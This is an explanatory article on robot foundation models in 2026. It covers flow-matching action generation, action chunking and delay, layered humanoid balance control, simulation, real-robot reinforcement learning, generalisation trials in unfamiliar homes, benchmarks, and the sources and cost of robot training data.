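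π0 used flow matching, a method from image generation that starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a movement. Kadam and Parsa call it the current default in the leading systems. For each training example, software takes a recorded sequence of actions, *A*, and random noise of the same size, *ε*, and mixes them:

*A*^*τ* = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

Here *τ* runs from 0, which gives pure noise, to 1, which gives the recorded actions. The network receives the mixture, the value of *τ* and the robot's observations. It learns to predict the velocity *A* − *ε*, meaning the direction and distance from the noise to the recorded actions. (Black and colleagues print this difference the other way round, but the procedure they use at run time needs *A* − *ε*.)

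Suppose the recorded target for a single joint is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the noise is −1.4. A quarter of the way from the noise to the target, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−1.4) = −0.9, and the correct velocity is 0.6 − (−1.4) = 2. At run time, the policy has no recorded action to aim for, so it starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the velocity the network predicts. With perfect predictions, the value in this example would rise by 0.2 a step, from −1.4 to 0.6.

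Taking several small steps lets the policy choose the handle or the rim instead of averaging the two grasps. At the start, the noise doesn't indicate which grasp to use, so the best prediction points towards their average, and a single large step would end there. After one small step, the half-formed movement is slightly closer to one grasp. The next prediction points more towards that grasp, and by the last step the policy has settled on the handle or the rim. Different starting noise may lead to the other grasp.

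Physical Intelligence's later models combine the two methods. π0.5 learns with tokens during pretraining, because this is faster, and then gains an action expert that uses flow matching at run time. Adding an untrained action expert can damage what the main network learned from the web, so in π0.7 the expert's training signal does not change that network. π0.7 needs only five steps to produce a movement.

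### Action chunks and delay

On a desktop graphics card, π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce an output. Processing the images, the instruction and the joint readings takes 46 milliseconds, and the ten flow-matching steps take the other 27. A robot that moves to 50 targets a second needs a new target every 20 milliseconds, so the policy can't compute them one at a time.

It therefore outputs a chunk of 50 actions, which covers one second. The robot carries out the first 25, discards the rest and gets a new chunk based on new pictures. Between pictures, the policy does not use the cameras. If the cup slips just after the robot takes a picture, more than half a second can pass before the arm responds.

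Chunks also reduce the number of decisions the policy makes. A two-minute task at this rate involves 6,000 actions but only 240 chunks. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that roboticists often justify long chunks on the grounds that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. The drawback is that the robot reacts late, which matters little when it folds a towel but a great deal when it catches a falling object.

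The transitions between chunks also cause problems. A robot that waits for each new chunk pauses every half second, but one that keeps moving while the computer works can jerk, because the new chunk may follow a different plan, such as approaching the cup from the other side. Real-time chunking keeps the actions that the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready, and generates the rest to follow smoothly from them. Training for π0.7 includes simulated delays of up to 12 actions, or 240 milliseconds.

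The delay also depends on where the computer is. Kadam and Parsa compared the main VLAs and found that whenever researchers named their hardware, the full model ran on a desktop or data-centre processor. Computers small enough to fit inside a robot handled at most part of the work. Running π0 over Wi-Fi added a tolerable 13 milliseconds but made the robot dependent on a connection.

### A separate layer for balance

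A robot on wheels can go half a second without new information, but a humanoid could fall over in that time. Makers of humanoids therefore often divide control into layers that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a system with three layers.

| Layer | Job | Inputs | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the instruction, and sets the next goal | Scene and language | Slowest |
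| System 1 | Turns the goal into target positions for every joint | Head and palm cameras, fingertip touch sensors, joint positions | 200 times a second |
| System 0 | Moves the joints towards their targets while keeping balance | Joint positions and the motion of the body | 1,000 times a second |

When the robot lifts a heavy pan at arm's length, its centre of mass shifts forward. System 0 can adjust the hips and ankles five times before System 1 sends the next target. It is this fast partly because it has only 10 million parameters, compared with π0's 3.3 billion, and processes no images. According to Figure, System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

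The layers can also interfere with each other. *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studied a humanoid whose upper layer sends desired movements to a balance controller. If the upper layer commands a lean and a reach at the same time, the controller may reduce the lean to prevent a fall, leaving the hand in the wrong place. The gap between commanded and actual positions was larger for the humanoid when it moved about than for a two-armed robot working in one spot. Yang and colleagues trained their policy to predict both each command and the position the body will actually reach, so that it can learn to allow for the controller's changes.

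### Why balance is easier to simulate than handling

Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation. Its engineers converted over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement into motions for the robot's joints, and the network learned to reproduce them without falling. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting the policy towards those that scored higher. More than 200,000 simulated robots practised in parallel, which even at real-time speed would add up to almost 23 years of practice in an hour.

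Engineers narrow the sim-to-real gap by randomising the physics in simulation. One simulated robot may have a slippery floor, another a weak motor and a third a heavier arm. A policy that works on all of them has a good chance of working on the real robot, provided that real conditions fall within the simulated range.

This works for balance partly because the physics of a robot's own body on a firm floor is predictable. System 0 also uses no cameras, so it doesn't matter whether the simulated kitchen looks real. The score is easy to compute, because software can measure how closely the robot followed the motion and whether it fell. The controller also gets fresh readings every millisecond and can correct a small error before it grows.

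Handling objects has few of these advantages. Contact is hard to simulate, and because the policy needs images, the simulated objects must look right as well as move correctly. Someone also has to build each scene and define success for each chore. *ZimaBlue* (2026), which presents a robot model from a group called Joy Future Academy, concludes that simulation still misses much of the real world's variety of appearances, materials and contacts.

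VLAs and balance controllers differ in how much they rely on simulation. Several recent VLAs train on simulated handling alongside real recordings, which can correct the simulation's errors. A balance controller like System 0 can go straight from simulation to a real robot.

### Alternatives to the VLA

The image-and-text model inside a VLA has learned what a cup is but little about what happens when someone tips one over. The VLA has to learn that from robot recordings, which are expensive. World-action models are meant to avoid this by starting from a model that generates video. They learn to predict future images together with the actions that lead to them, while a VLA learns to predict only actions.

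A video of a person washing up shows how plates slide and water pours, but it is hard to use in ordinary VLA training because it contains no joint angles or motor commands. ZimaBlue first learns to predict what comes next in first-person videos of people and robots. It then trains on recordings from many kinds of robots, which connect changes in the image with actions. Finally, it trains on the robot that it will control.

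But generating video is slow. Kadam and Parsa describe DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters that controls a robot about seven times a second, even after engineers made it 38 times faster. It also replaces its predicted images with real ones after each chunk to keep prediction errors from building up. *ZimaBlue* divides the work between a large network that models how the scene changes and one a tenth of its size that uses the results to choose actions. Together with other optimisations, this cut the delay from 450 to 33 milliseconds.

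World-action models tend to be weaker than VLAs at following and reasoning about language. It is also unclear how much of their promise comes from predicting the future and how much from training on more video. Kadam and Parsa found few controlled comparisons of models with and without future prediction.

The two designs are already merging. π0.7 is a VLA, but a separate image-generating model can supply it with pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A picture of the gripper on the fridge handle shows how to grip it, a detail missing from the instruction "Open the fridge door". The policy then only has to find the movements that lead from the current picture to the desired one. The robot gets a new picture whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds.

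The company Generalist (2026) reports that it trained about 99% of the parameters of its model, GEN-1, from scratch instead of starting from an existing language or video model. It argues that roboticists borrowed such models because they lacked robot data, and it calls vision-language training a "crutch" that a company with enough data of its own can do without.

Some evidence from Physical Intelligence is consistent with this. When Black and colleagues left web data out of π0.5's robot training, the robot's overall success on household tasks did not change significantly, but it got worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects. The test is inconclusive because π0.5 had still started from a model trained on the web, and Generalist's post gives no side-by-side comparison. Generalist's argument is plausible for motor skills, but a robot that must respond to any word a customer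 might use will probably need knowledge from the web.

### Practice on real robots

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π∗0.6* that a policy trained only by imitation can at best match its demonstrators. Teleoperators are often slow, and they don't make the same mistakes as the policy. Amin's team, also at Physical Intelligence, therefore used a method called RECAP, which applies reinforcement learning to real robots' own attempts.

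1. The robot attempts a task many times. People record whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
2. Engineers train a second network, called a value function, to estimate how much longer the task will take from any point.
3. They compare its estimates before and after each stretch of movement. This gives the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the movement turned out than expected.
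4. They mark each movement as good or bad according to its advantage, and train the policy on all of them with the mark as an extra input.
5. At run time, they set the mark to "good".

Suppose a robot is making coffee and the value function estimates that 40 seconds remain. One second later, the estimate is 35. The robot has used one second and come five seconds closer to finishing, so the advantage is four seconds. If it had spilled the coffee and the estimate had risen to 45, the advantage would have been minus six.

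The policy can surpass its demonstrators because its attempts vary. Some movements are faster or more secure than usual, and the marks let the policy learn to repeat them. The bad movements serve as examples of what to avoid. Engineers can then repeat the cycle with the improved policy.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One policy made espresso drinks for 13 hours. However, these gains required physical robots running in real time, and nobody can run 200,000 of them in parallel as Figure did in simulation. People still had to judge the attempts and step in with corrections, and each improved policy specialised in one task.

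π0.7 partly removes that last limitation. Ai and colleagues trained it on recordings from the specialised policies, among much other data, and labelled the recordings with their speed, their quality and any mistakes. At run time, they ask for a fast performance of the highest quality with no mistakes. The resulting general model roughly matched the specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, without separate fine-tuning for each task. Its throughput fell when Ai's team left out either the labels or the recordings of robots working on their own. One model can therefore take over skills that several others gained through practice, and the company doesn't have to repeat the practice for each new version.

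## How well do robots work in places they have not seen?

A robot that makes espresso for 13 hours in one kitchen may fail in another where the machine has different buttons and the cups are on a high shelf. A human cleaner can start work in almost any house after asking where things are kept. When Black and colleagues introduced π0.5 in April 2025, they called generalisation (transfer to new settings and objects) the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity.

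In 2026, developers and testers published success rates for leading models ranging from under 4% to 99%. Much of the spread comes from what was new to the robot, and the rest from how hard the tasks were and how strict the scoring was.

### Epoch AI's five grades

In their February 2026 assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks, judging each by the robot that did it best. At the "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and "validated in lab" means most of the necessary skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings. In "pilot deployment", robots do the task in the real world, but only in a small area or a narrow role. "Production deployment" requires commercial use with proven economic value. Ten of the tasks illustrate the range of grades.

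| Task | Grade | Best evidence | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater inspection | Production | Several years of commercial use | Works in open water |
| Warehouse picking | Production | Over 99% reliable | Thousands of object types, in a stable setting |
| Food delivery | Pilot | Deliveries to paying customers | Small zones in a few cities |
| Sorting packages | Validated in lab | About 95% accuracy for an hour, at a quarter of human speed | Not shown |
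| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Every part shown, but often not at the first try | New homes and objects |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | Different robots do different parts | New homes for wiping and storing, but not for the dishwasher |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Rigid plugs in easily reached ports, at 27 seconds each | Not shown |
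| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Single skills, such as grilling meat | Not shown |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws | Not shown |

Robots do best where the surroundings are predictable or mistakes are harmless. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Warehouse robots handle a huge variety of goods, but engineers can design the building around the robots. A homeowner may buy new pans or move the sofa, and won't want to retrain the robot each time.

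Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations came from robots fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and they advise readers not to assume that skills transfer unless a test shows they do. Among the household tasks, laundry and tidying were the exceptions. The model π0.5, trained on data from about 104 homes, did nearly as well in unfamiliar homes as a model trained in the test homes.

Later results have filled some of the gaps. In February, no robot had been shown taking a rubbish bag out of an indoor bin, but π0.7 has since replaced the bag in one. It also peels vegetables and slices zucchini. People had done this preparation in advance for the cooking robots that Rivière and Denain reviewed. But π0.7 had trained on these tasks, and slicing a zucchini is still far from cooking a meal. The evidence has improved most for tidying, making beds and folding towels, because Figure has now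 tested a humanoid on these chores in 30 homes.

### Thirty rented homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was "doing tasks without any new training". Its robot used a model called Helix 2.5 to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr).

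Figure scored the tasks strictly, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* by 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology). To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It had to fold each towel completely and place it in a basket. The pillows and the corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the mattress and lie flat. Figure gave no partial credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. If the success rate for tidying was close to the overall rate of 56%, a robot with 14 toys put each one away correctly about 96% of the time.

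Figure calls the test zero-shot because the homes and objects were new. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for the three chores. But Figure had already trained a separate policy for each chore, using data from other places, and it kept each policy fixed across all the homes. The trial therefore shows that a robot can do a chore it was trained on in a home it has not seen, but not that it could do a different chore on request, such as cleaning the windows.

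If the 420 trials are independent, the 56.4% success rate has a standard error of √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420), or 2.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 61%. But the robot did an average of 14 trials per home, and a cramped bedroom could cause several of them to fail. A correlation of just 0.1 between trials in the same home would widen the interval to about 49% to 64%. Even at the top of that range, the robot would fail more than a third of the time.

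Figure attributes much of the success to Index, its large dataset of recorded human behaviour. Helix 2.5 trained first on Index and then on the three chores. An otherwise identical network that trained only on the chores succeeded in 9% of trials. None of the chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, so the pretraining data mostly showed other activities. Index is so large, however, that even a small share could provide a lot of practice. Figure reports that it grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, and 1.90% of one day's growth at that rate would be over 900 hours.

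The 9% is also a weak baseline, because that network had no pretraining, whereas Figure's own Helix 02, like most VLAs, started from an image-and-text model. The comparison shows that Index is much better than no pretraining, but not how much it adds to an image-and-text model.

Figure also compared Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained on data from its test site. Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate in unfamiliar homes with half as much data on the chores. This is good evidence of transfer. But the older policy apparently still failed often at a familiar site, which suggests that unfamiliar surroundings are only part of the problem.

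Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. The models' errors in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly with each doubling. Before training the largest model, Figure used the smaller ones to predict its error, and missed by only 0.54% of the total change in error over the eightfold range. Figure calls this the first human-to-robot scaling law measured on a humanoid. Such a law would help a company decide whether more data is worth the cost, but this one covers only three doublings and measures prediction error rather than finished chores.

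Figure ran and scored the trials itself, although ifanr describes the evaluation as blind. 智东西 (Zhidx) reports in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) that the company released about four hours of video. That averages 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, but tidying one room took about a minute and a half, so the footage probably leaves out many trials. The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels.

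### New tasks and new bodies

π0.7 has faced more kinds of novelty than Helix 2.5, though in fewer homes. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, with 14 series of three to six instructions. It followed many more of them than π0.5 did. This is a more lenient measure than Figure's, because a robot gets credit for each instruction it follows even if it fails the next.

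The team also gave the robot instructions that reversed its training data, in which rubbish went into the bin and dishes into a tub. Earlier models struggled because they had partly learned to ignore the instructions and repeat whatever usually happened in such a scene. π0.7 did much better. A household robot needs to be able to follow instructions that differ from its training, because families keep things in different places.

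Another test used a robot body that was new to the task. Most of the company's data on folding laundry came from small, light arms, and none came from the UR5e, a longer and heavier industrial arm. With a pair of UR5e arms, π0.7 folded a T-shirt in 80% of trials. Ten expert teleoperators, who also knew the small arms but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e, succeeded in 80.6%. The comparison is a fair test of transfer, but a person folding the shirt by hand would hardly ever fail. Operators of the small arms often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. π0.7 instead gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better.

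Unfamiliar tasks were harder, especially long ones. π0.7 could press the plunger of a French press, wipe a pair of headphones and spin a desk fan, although Ai and colleagues had collected no robot data for these tasks. But it failed to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which can take up to five minutes of handling, unless a person talked it through each step, such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. They then used the coaching sessions to train a policy to give these instructions, and the robot did about as well with the policy as with the human coach.

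Coaching of this kind takes little effort because nobody has to teleoperate the robot, but somebody must still teach each long task. The tasks may also have been less new than they seem, since similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in other groups' robot data. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how new an instruction is to a model with such broad training. Physical Intelligence designed and ran all of these tests itself.

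Generalist reports that GEN-1 reached 99% success on tasks after about an hour of robot data for each, nearly twice the figure for Helix 2.5. The two figures can't be compared directly, because GEN-1 had data on the same tasks it was tested on. Its result shows how quickly the model learns a task, but is little evidence of whether the robot could do that task in an unfamiliar house. Generalist, too, judged its own model's performance.

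The closest parallel to Figure's trial comes from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA that stored shoes, packed bags, organised tables and tidied sofas in rooms and with objects it had never seen. As in Figure's trial, the model had trained on the tasks. The largest version succeeded in 79% of trials and a medium-sized one in 75%.

Xiaomi's baseline is more informative than Figure's. It was built from an ordinary image-and-text model without the pretraining on recorded movements, and it succeeded in 26% of trials. The medium-sized model's 49-point lead over it shows how much those recordings add to knowledge from the web. But the two companies' success rates are not comparable, because Xiaomi's robots did different chores and had wheels instead of legs. Xiaomi also scored its own trials.

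Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* makes the broadest claims. According to the company, the model can do tasks it was not trained on, adapt to any two-armed robot within a few hours, and screw in a light bulb. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes the model controlling the legs, torso, arms and hands of a humanoid called Apollo from a single instruction. The model also tied knots and sealed a plastic bag using a five-fingered hand with 22 joints.

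Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity" and control of robots of any shape or size. Tying a knot with a robot hand is impressive, and one model that can control so many bodies would save a lot of work. But these are the developer's descriptions of its own models, and they don't show how often a robot succeeds in an unfamiliar home.

### Sixty-one actions in a row

In January 2026, Figure released a video of Helix 02 emptying a dishwasher, putting the dishes away, reloading the machine and starting it. Figure describes this as one continuous four-minute task with no human intervention. The task involved 61 actions, according to *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026).

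If failures are independent and any one of them ruins the task, as in the earlier 20-step example, a robot that succeeds at 99% of its actions would finish a 61-action run about 54% of the time (0.99⁶¹). To finish 99% of its runs, it would need to succeed at about 99.98% of its actions (0.99^(1/61)), which means failing about once in 6,000 actions.

Such reliability also takes a long time to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a robot completes at least 99% of its runs, an evaluator would have to watch about 300 runs without a failure, which would take 20 hours at four minutes each. One video of a successful run is compatible with almost any success rate, since even a robot that succeeds a tenth of the time needs only ten attempts on average to produce one.

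A robot can be reliable without being nearly perfect at each movement if it notices its mistakes and rarely breaks anything. Suppose it notices every failed action and gets one more try, which also succeeds 99% of the time. Each action then fails only once in 10,000, and the whole run succeeds 99.4% of the time. If one failure in ten is irreversible, such as a dropped glass, the run's success rate falls to about 94%.

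Helix 2.5 can notice and correct some of its mistakes. Zhidx reports that in one video it failed to grasp the last item on the floor, moved to a different angle and tried again. When a duvet was badly placed, it stepped back or walked round to the other side of the bed. But it failed in 44% of trials, so it either missed many of its mistakes or could not correct them.

### Demonstrations, benchmarks and blind tests

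Videos usually show successes and seldom reveal how much practice the robot had. For example, Physical Intelligence's robots soon completed most of the chores in Benjie Holson's robot "Olympics", but Rivière and Denain put their average success rate at around 52%. Holson told Scientific American that a person had first teleoperated the robot hundreds of times for each task. In the key-turning videos, the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which led Rivière and Denain to suspect that it had trained on those locks. The videos show that a camera-guided gripper is precise enough to use a key, which surprised Holson, but they don't show that the robot could open an unfamiliar door.

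Simulated benchmarks replace chosen clips with thousands of repeatable trials. They are cheap and let researchers compare many models, but the results depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Xiaomi's model set a record on each of these three:

| Simulated test | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 kitchen tasks | 74.5% | 62.1% |
| RoboCasa365, 50 kitchen tasks | 57.4% | 16.9% |
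| RoboDojo, 42 tasks | 13.9% | 6.9% |

Even within RoboCasa365, the success rate of Xiaomi's model fell from 80.2% on simple tasks in its training data to 32.1% on multi-step tasks that were not in that data. A model that leads a benchmark can fail a quarter of the time or six times in seven.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the hardest of these tests. It argues that existing benchmarks rely on short, similar tasks, so its own includes fitting tubes into narrow holes, remembering an object that has moved out of sight, and following instructions for tasks absent from the training data. The best of the 30 policies it trained and tested succeeded in 8.8% of trials, while people teleoperating the same simulated robot succeeded in 76%. Xiaomi later reported 13.9% from its own run of the test, but only 3.6% on the tasks absent from the training data.

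The test also shows how much policies depend on familiar scenery. For 12 of the tasks, Chen and colleagues changed the background, the lighting and the objects to be handled, and added as many as 25 pieces of clutter. The policy that ranked first overall scored 22 out of 100 in the standard scenes, counting partial progress, and 1.6 in the altered ones. Nearly all the others also lost most of their points. A policy can therefore appear to have learned a task when it has only learned to do it against one background.

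The human operators also had failures in simulation, which suggests that simulation can exaggerate the difficulty. Chen and colleagues therefore added 18 tasks on real two-armed robots. Human operators completed every trial, while the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8%. It stacked bowls in six of ten attempts but never plugged in a charger. The operators used the same arms and grippers, so the hardware was good enough for these tasks. This supports Binder's view that control is what robots lack.

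These results are far below Xiaomi's 79% partly because the tasks demand more precision. The policies also had only 100 demonstrations of each task, and the ranking of 3 July 2026 did not include π0.7 or Helix 2.5. Headline figures usually omit such details. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its 88% figure from Stanford's AI Index. That failure rate and Xiaomi's 79% success rate can both be true, because "household tasks" can mean anything from picking up a shoe to cleaning a kitchen.

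RoboDojo's procedures for real robots also address the problem that developers usually grade their own work. Before each trial, the person running it lays a transparent picture of the intended scene over the live camera image and moves the objects until the two match. Three people then score the recording double-blind, so they can't favor a particular policy. Teams that want a verified place in the ranking must publish their model and videos, and pass a check on layouts they have not seen. This makes the comparison fair, but testing at a fixed workbench with controlled lighting is still very different from testing in 30 homes.

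RoboArena trades some of that control for variety. Volunteers run pairs of policies on real robots without knowing which is which, and judge which did better. The results determine each policy's rating, in a system like the Elo system in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that this takes fewer expensive trials, and that tasks from many people make it harder to tune a policy to the test. But an Elo rating only ranks policies against one another, so the top policy could still fail most of the time.

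Blind comparison doesn't prevent all manipulation. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered as RoboArena evaluators but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. If a team can guess which policy is its own and abandon the comparisons it is losing, its rating will rise even though its policy hasn't improved. Organisers can reduce the risk by counting unfinished comparisons or by using evaluators who have no policy in the contest.

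## Where does training data for robots come from, and does more of it help?

In Figure's and Xiaomi's trials, robots pretrained on recorded movement succeeded more than half the time, while those without this pretraining usually failed. Such recordings are scarce. Language models learned from text that was already online, but Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that no comparable public stock of robot data exists. Companies have to produce their own, and how quickly and cheaply they can do so could determine when capable robots arrive.

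### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (August 2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At about one year of data per year, collecting as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

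The estimate is easy to reproduce for text alone. Potter writes that the biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words, which would take 119,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without stopping. But the result depends heavily on the model. GPT-3, released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens, or only 1,800 years of reading. Goldberg told UC Berkeley News that robots will probably need much more data than chatbots because physical skills are more complex, in an interview that appears in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot needs, so the estimate shows only how much less data robotics has than language models.

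Text and images can't fill the gap because a policy has to learn which movement goes with which picture. A recipe gives the order of the steps but not the angle of the cook's wrist. Video comes closer, and Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds 35,000 years of it. But software struggles to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from two-dimensional footage.

Goldberg's remedy is to put robots to work early by combining learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Conventional software plans the arm's path and controls its motors, and engineers can test and repair each module separately. This makes the robots reliable enough to sell, and they record data as they work. Companies use the data to improve the robots and teach them related skills, which lead to new jobs and more varied data. Goldberg's examples are Waymo's taxis and the package-sorting machines of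 Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour and need a person's help, but over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data between them. Ambi has since moved from sorting packages to stacking them.

Those figures work out to one package every seven seconds, so Ambi's data covers a huge number of objects but few kinds of movement. Stacking is also much closer to sorting than cleaning a kitchen is. The method becomes powerful only with large fleets. Ten thousand robots working half the time would record 5,000 years of data a year. A million would record 100,000 years in about ten weeks, but companies can sell that many only if the robots are already useful.

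Goldberg accepts that purely learned systems will eventually win, and disagrees with their supporters only about when. He told UC Berkeley News that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive even within ten years, and that no robot could change a light bulb. Google DeepMind has since reported a robot that screws one in, which suggests that he was somewhat too pessimistic about the pace of progress.

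### Five ways to record movement

| Source | Main cost | Volume | What the recordings lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | About 1 year in the largest set Goldberg knew of | Usually touch, which the operator can't feel either |
| Hand-held grippers | A person with a gripper and cameras | Over 11 years at Xiaomi | The robot's arm, and usually force |
| First-person video | Payments to the people filming | Over 13 years a day at Figure | Motor commands, exact finger positions, force and touch |
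| Simulation | Computing, and building the scenes | Almost unlimited | Accurate contact, which matters less for walking |
| Working robots | Little beyond the robots, which earn money | 22 years at Ambi | Variety, and whatever the robots have no sensors for |

Teleoperation produces the data that fits a robot best, because the robot itself made every recorded movement. It is also the hardest to expand, since eight hours of work yield at most eight hours of data. Potter adds that, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training. Operators often can't feel the object, so they do by sight what they would normally do by touch. A policy trained to copy someone fumbling with a bottle cap learns the same clumsy movements.

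People can record training data without a robot by using hand-held grippers. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes over 100,000 hours of recordings that Xiaomi's collectors made in homes, shops, factories and offices, using grippers fitted with cameras. Labelling that much by hand would have been impractical, so software cut the recordings into equal pieces and used an image-and-text model to describe what changed in each. The software labelled the whole set in about two weeks. The robot's model still needed over 10,000 hours of robot data afterwards to learn to move real arms and to follow instructions such as "pick up the shoe" instead of descriptions of a change in the scene.

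The most serious omission from video is force. A video of someone holding an egg looks much the same whether the grip is gentle or nearly hard enough to crack the shell. Touch can be recorded, and *HA-Multi-Samples*, a public sample from a commercial dataset, combines six cameras with touch sensors that have 512 sensing points. But the sample lasts under four hours and covers 11 household tasks. Its touch and motion readings add little to storage, taking up about a thousandth as much space as the video. The harder part is that collectors would have to equip thousands of people with sensors, and a robot could use the readings fully only if its own hands had similar sensors.

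### The gap in 2026

First-person video has grown fastest. Figure's *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves doing chores or working in places such as restaurants and factories. Customers can also book one of these people to do their housework. 凤凰网's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026) reports that the app launched publicly on 26 August 2026, Beijing time, after four months of secret testing.

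Figure reported that the app was taking in 30 minutes of video every second. In September, 腾讯科技 gave the rate as 35 minutes. It had reached about 81 minutes by the time of a company meeting that Figure made public in October, according to 科创板日报's *Figure大会透露未来路线* (2026). Thirty-five minutes is 2,100 seconds, so at that rate Index gained 2,100 years of video per year.

| Month in 2026 | Minutes of video per second | Years of video per year | Time to collect 100,000 years |
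|---|---|---|---|
| August | 30 | 1,800 | 56 years |
| September | 35 | 2,100 | 48 years |
| October | 81 | 4,860 | 21 years |

Xiaomi's 100,000 hours are about 11 years of data. At the October rate, Index takes in more than that in a day.

Figure's other numbers are consistent with these rates. The app had 44,000 weekly users in August, so each would have uploaded about seven hours a week on average, which is believable for paid work. The number of videos rose from 16 million to 37.5 million in roughly eight weeks. If the upload rate stayed between its August and October levels, the new videos averaged between 7 and 18 minutes long. But all of these numbers come from Figure, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the rates.

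Adcock told the October meeting that data had cost $8.1 million in one week. At about 816,000 hours of video a week, that is about $10 an hour, so 100,000 years of video would cost nearly $9 billion. That is a lot of money for a robotics company, but the cost is no longer absurd, as it would be if every hour required a robot and an operator.

The rates are for uploads, though, and Figure does not train on everything it receives. Its software rejects poor recordings, analysts look for cheating, and a further step discards clips that closely resemble earlier ones. A usable hour therefore costs more than an uploaded one. The remaining data is varied, with 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 settings in every 1,000 hours by Figure's count, whereas Ambi's machines would spend the same time sorting about half a million packages.

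### What an hour of human video is worth

A robot learns less from an hour of human video than from an hour of data recorded on the robot itself. The video contains no motor commands, and a person's hand can make movements that a gripper can't. People also make different mistakes from robots, so the video seldom shows how to recover when a gripper closes beside a cup instead of around it.

Robots in Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big* could find their way through cluttered rooms after training only on first-person human video. Navigation requires much less precision than handling objects.

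Handling objects seems to need robot data as well. Physical Intelligence added human recordings to VLAs pretrained on different amounts of robot data. In one test, the robot data covered putting eggs into cartons, and only the human recordings showed how to sort them by colour. Without robot pretraining, the model represented human and robot recordings separately. As the robot data became more varied, the two sets of representations overlapped more, and the robot performed better on tasks that only people had demonstrated. This suggests that human video makes robot data more valuable but doesn't replace it.

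Figure's home trial partly contradicts this. Helix 2.5 started from random parameters and pretrained only on Index, yet this pretraining raised its success rate from 9% to 56%. The size of Index may explain the difference. Helix 2.5 still needed data on each chore, but half as much as the older Helix 02. That comparison is the closest thing to a measure of how much chore data human video can replace. By that measure, a vast amount of video saved half of a much smaller and more expensive dataset. This may still be worthwhile if the same video also halves the data needed for thousands of other chores.

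### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of data, computing or parameters used to build it. It lets a company estimate what more data would achieve before paying for it. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, fits this one:

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^*α*

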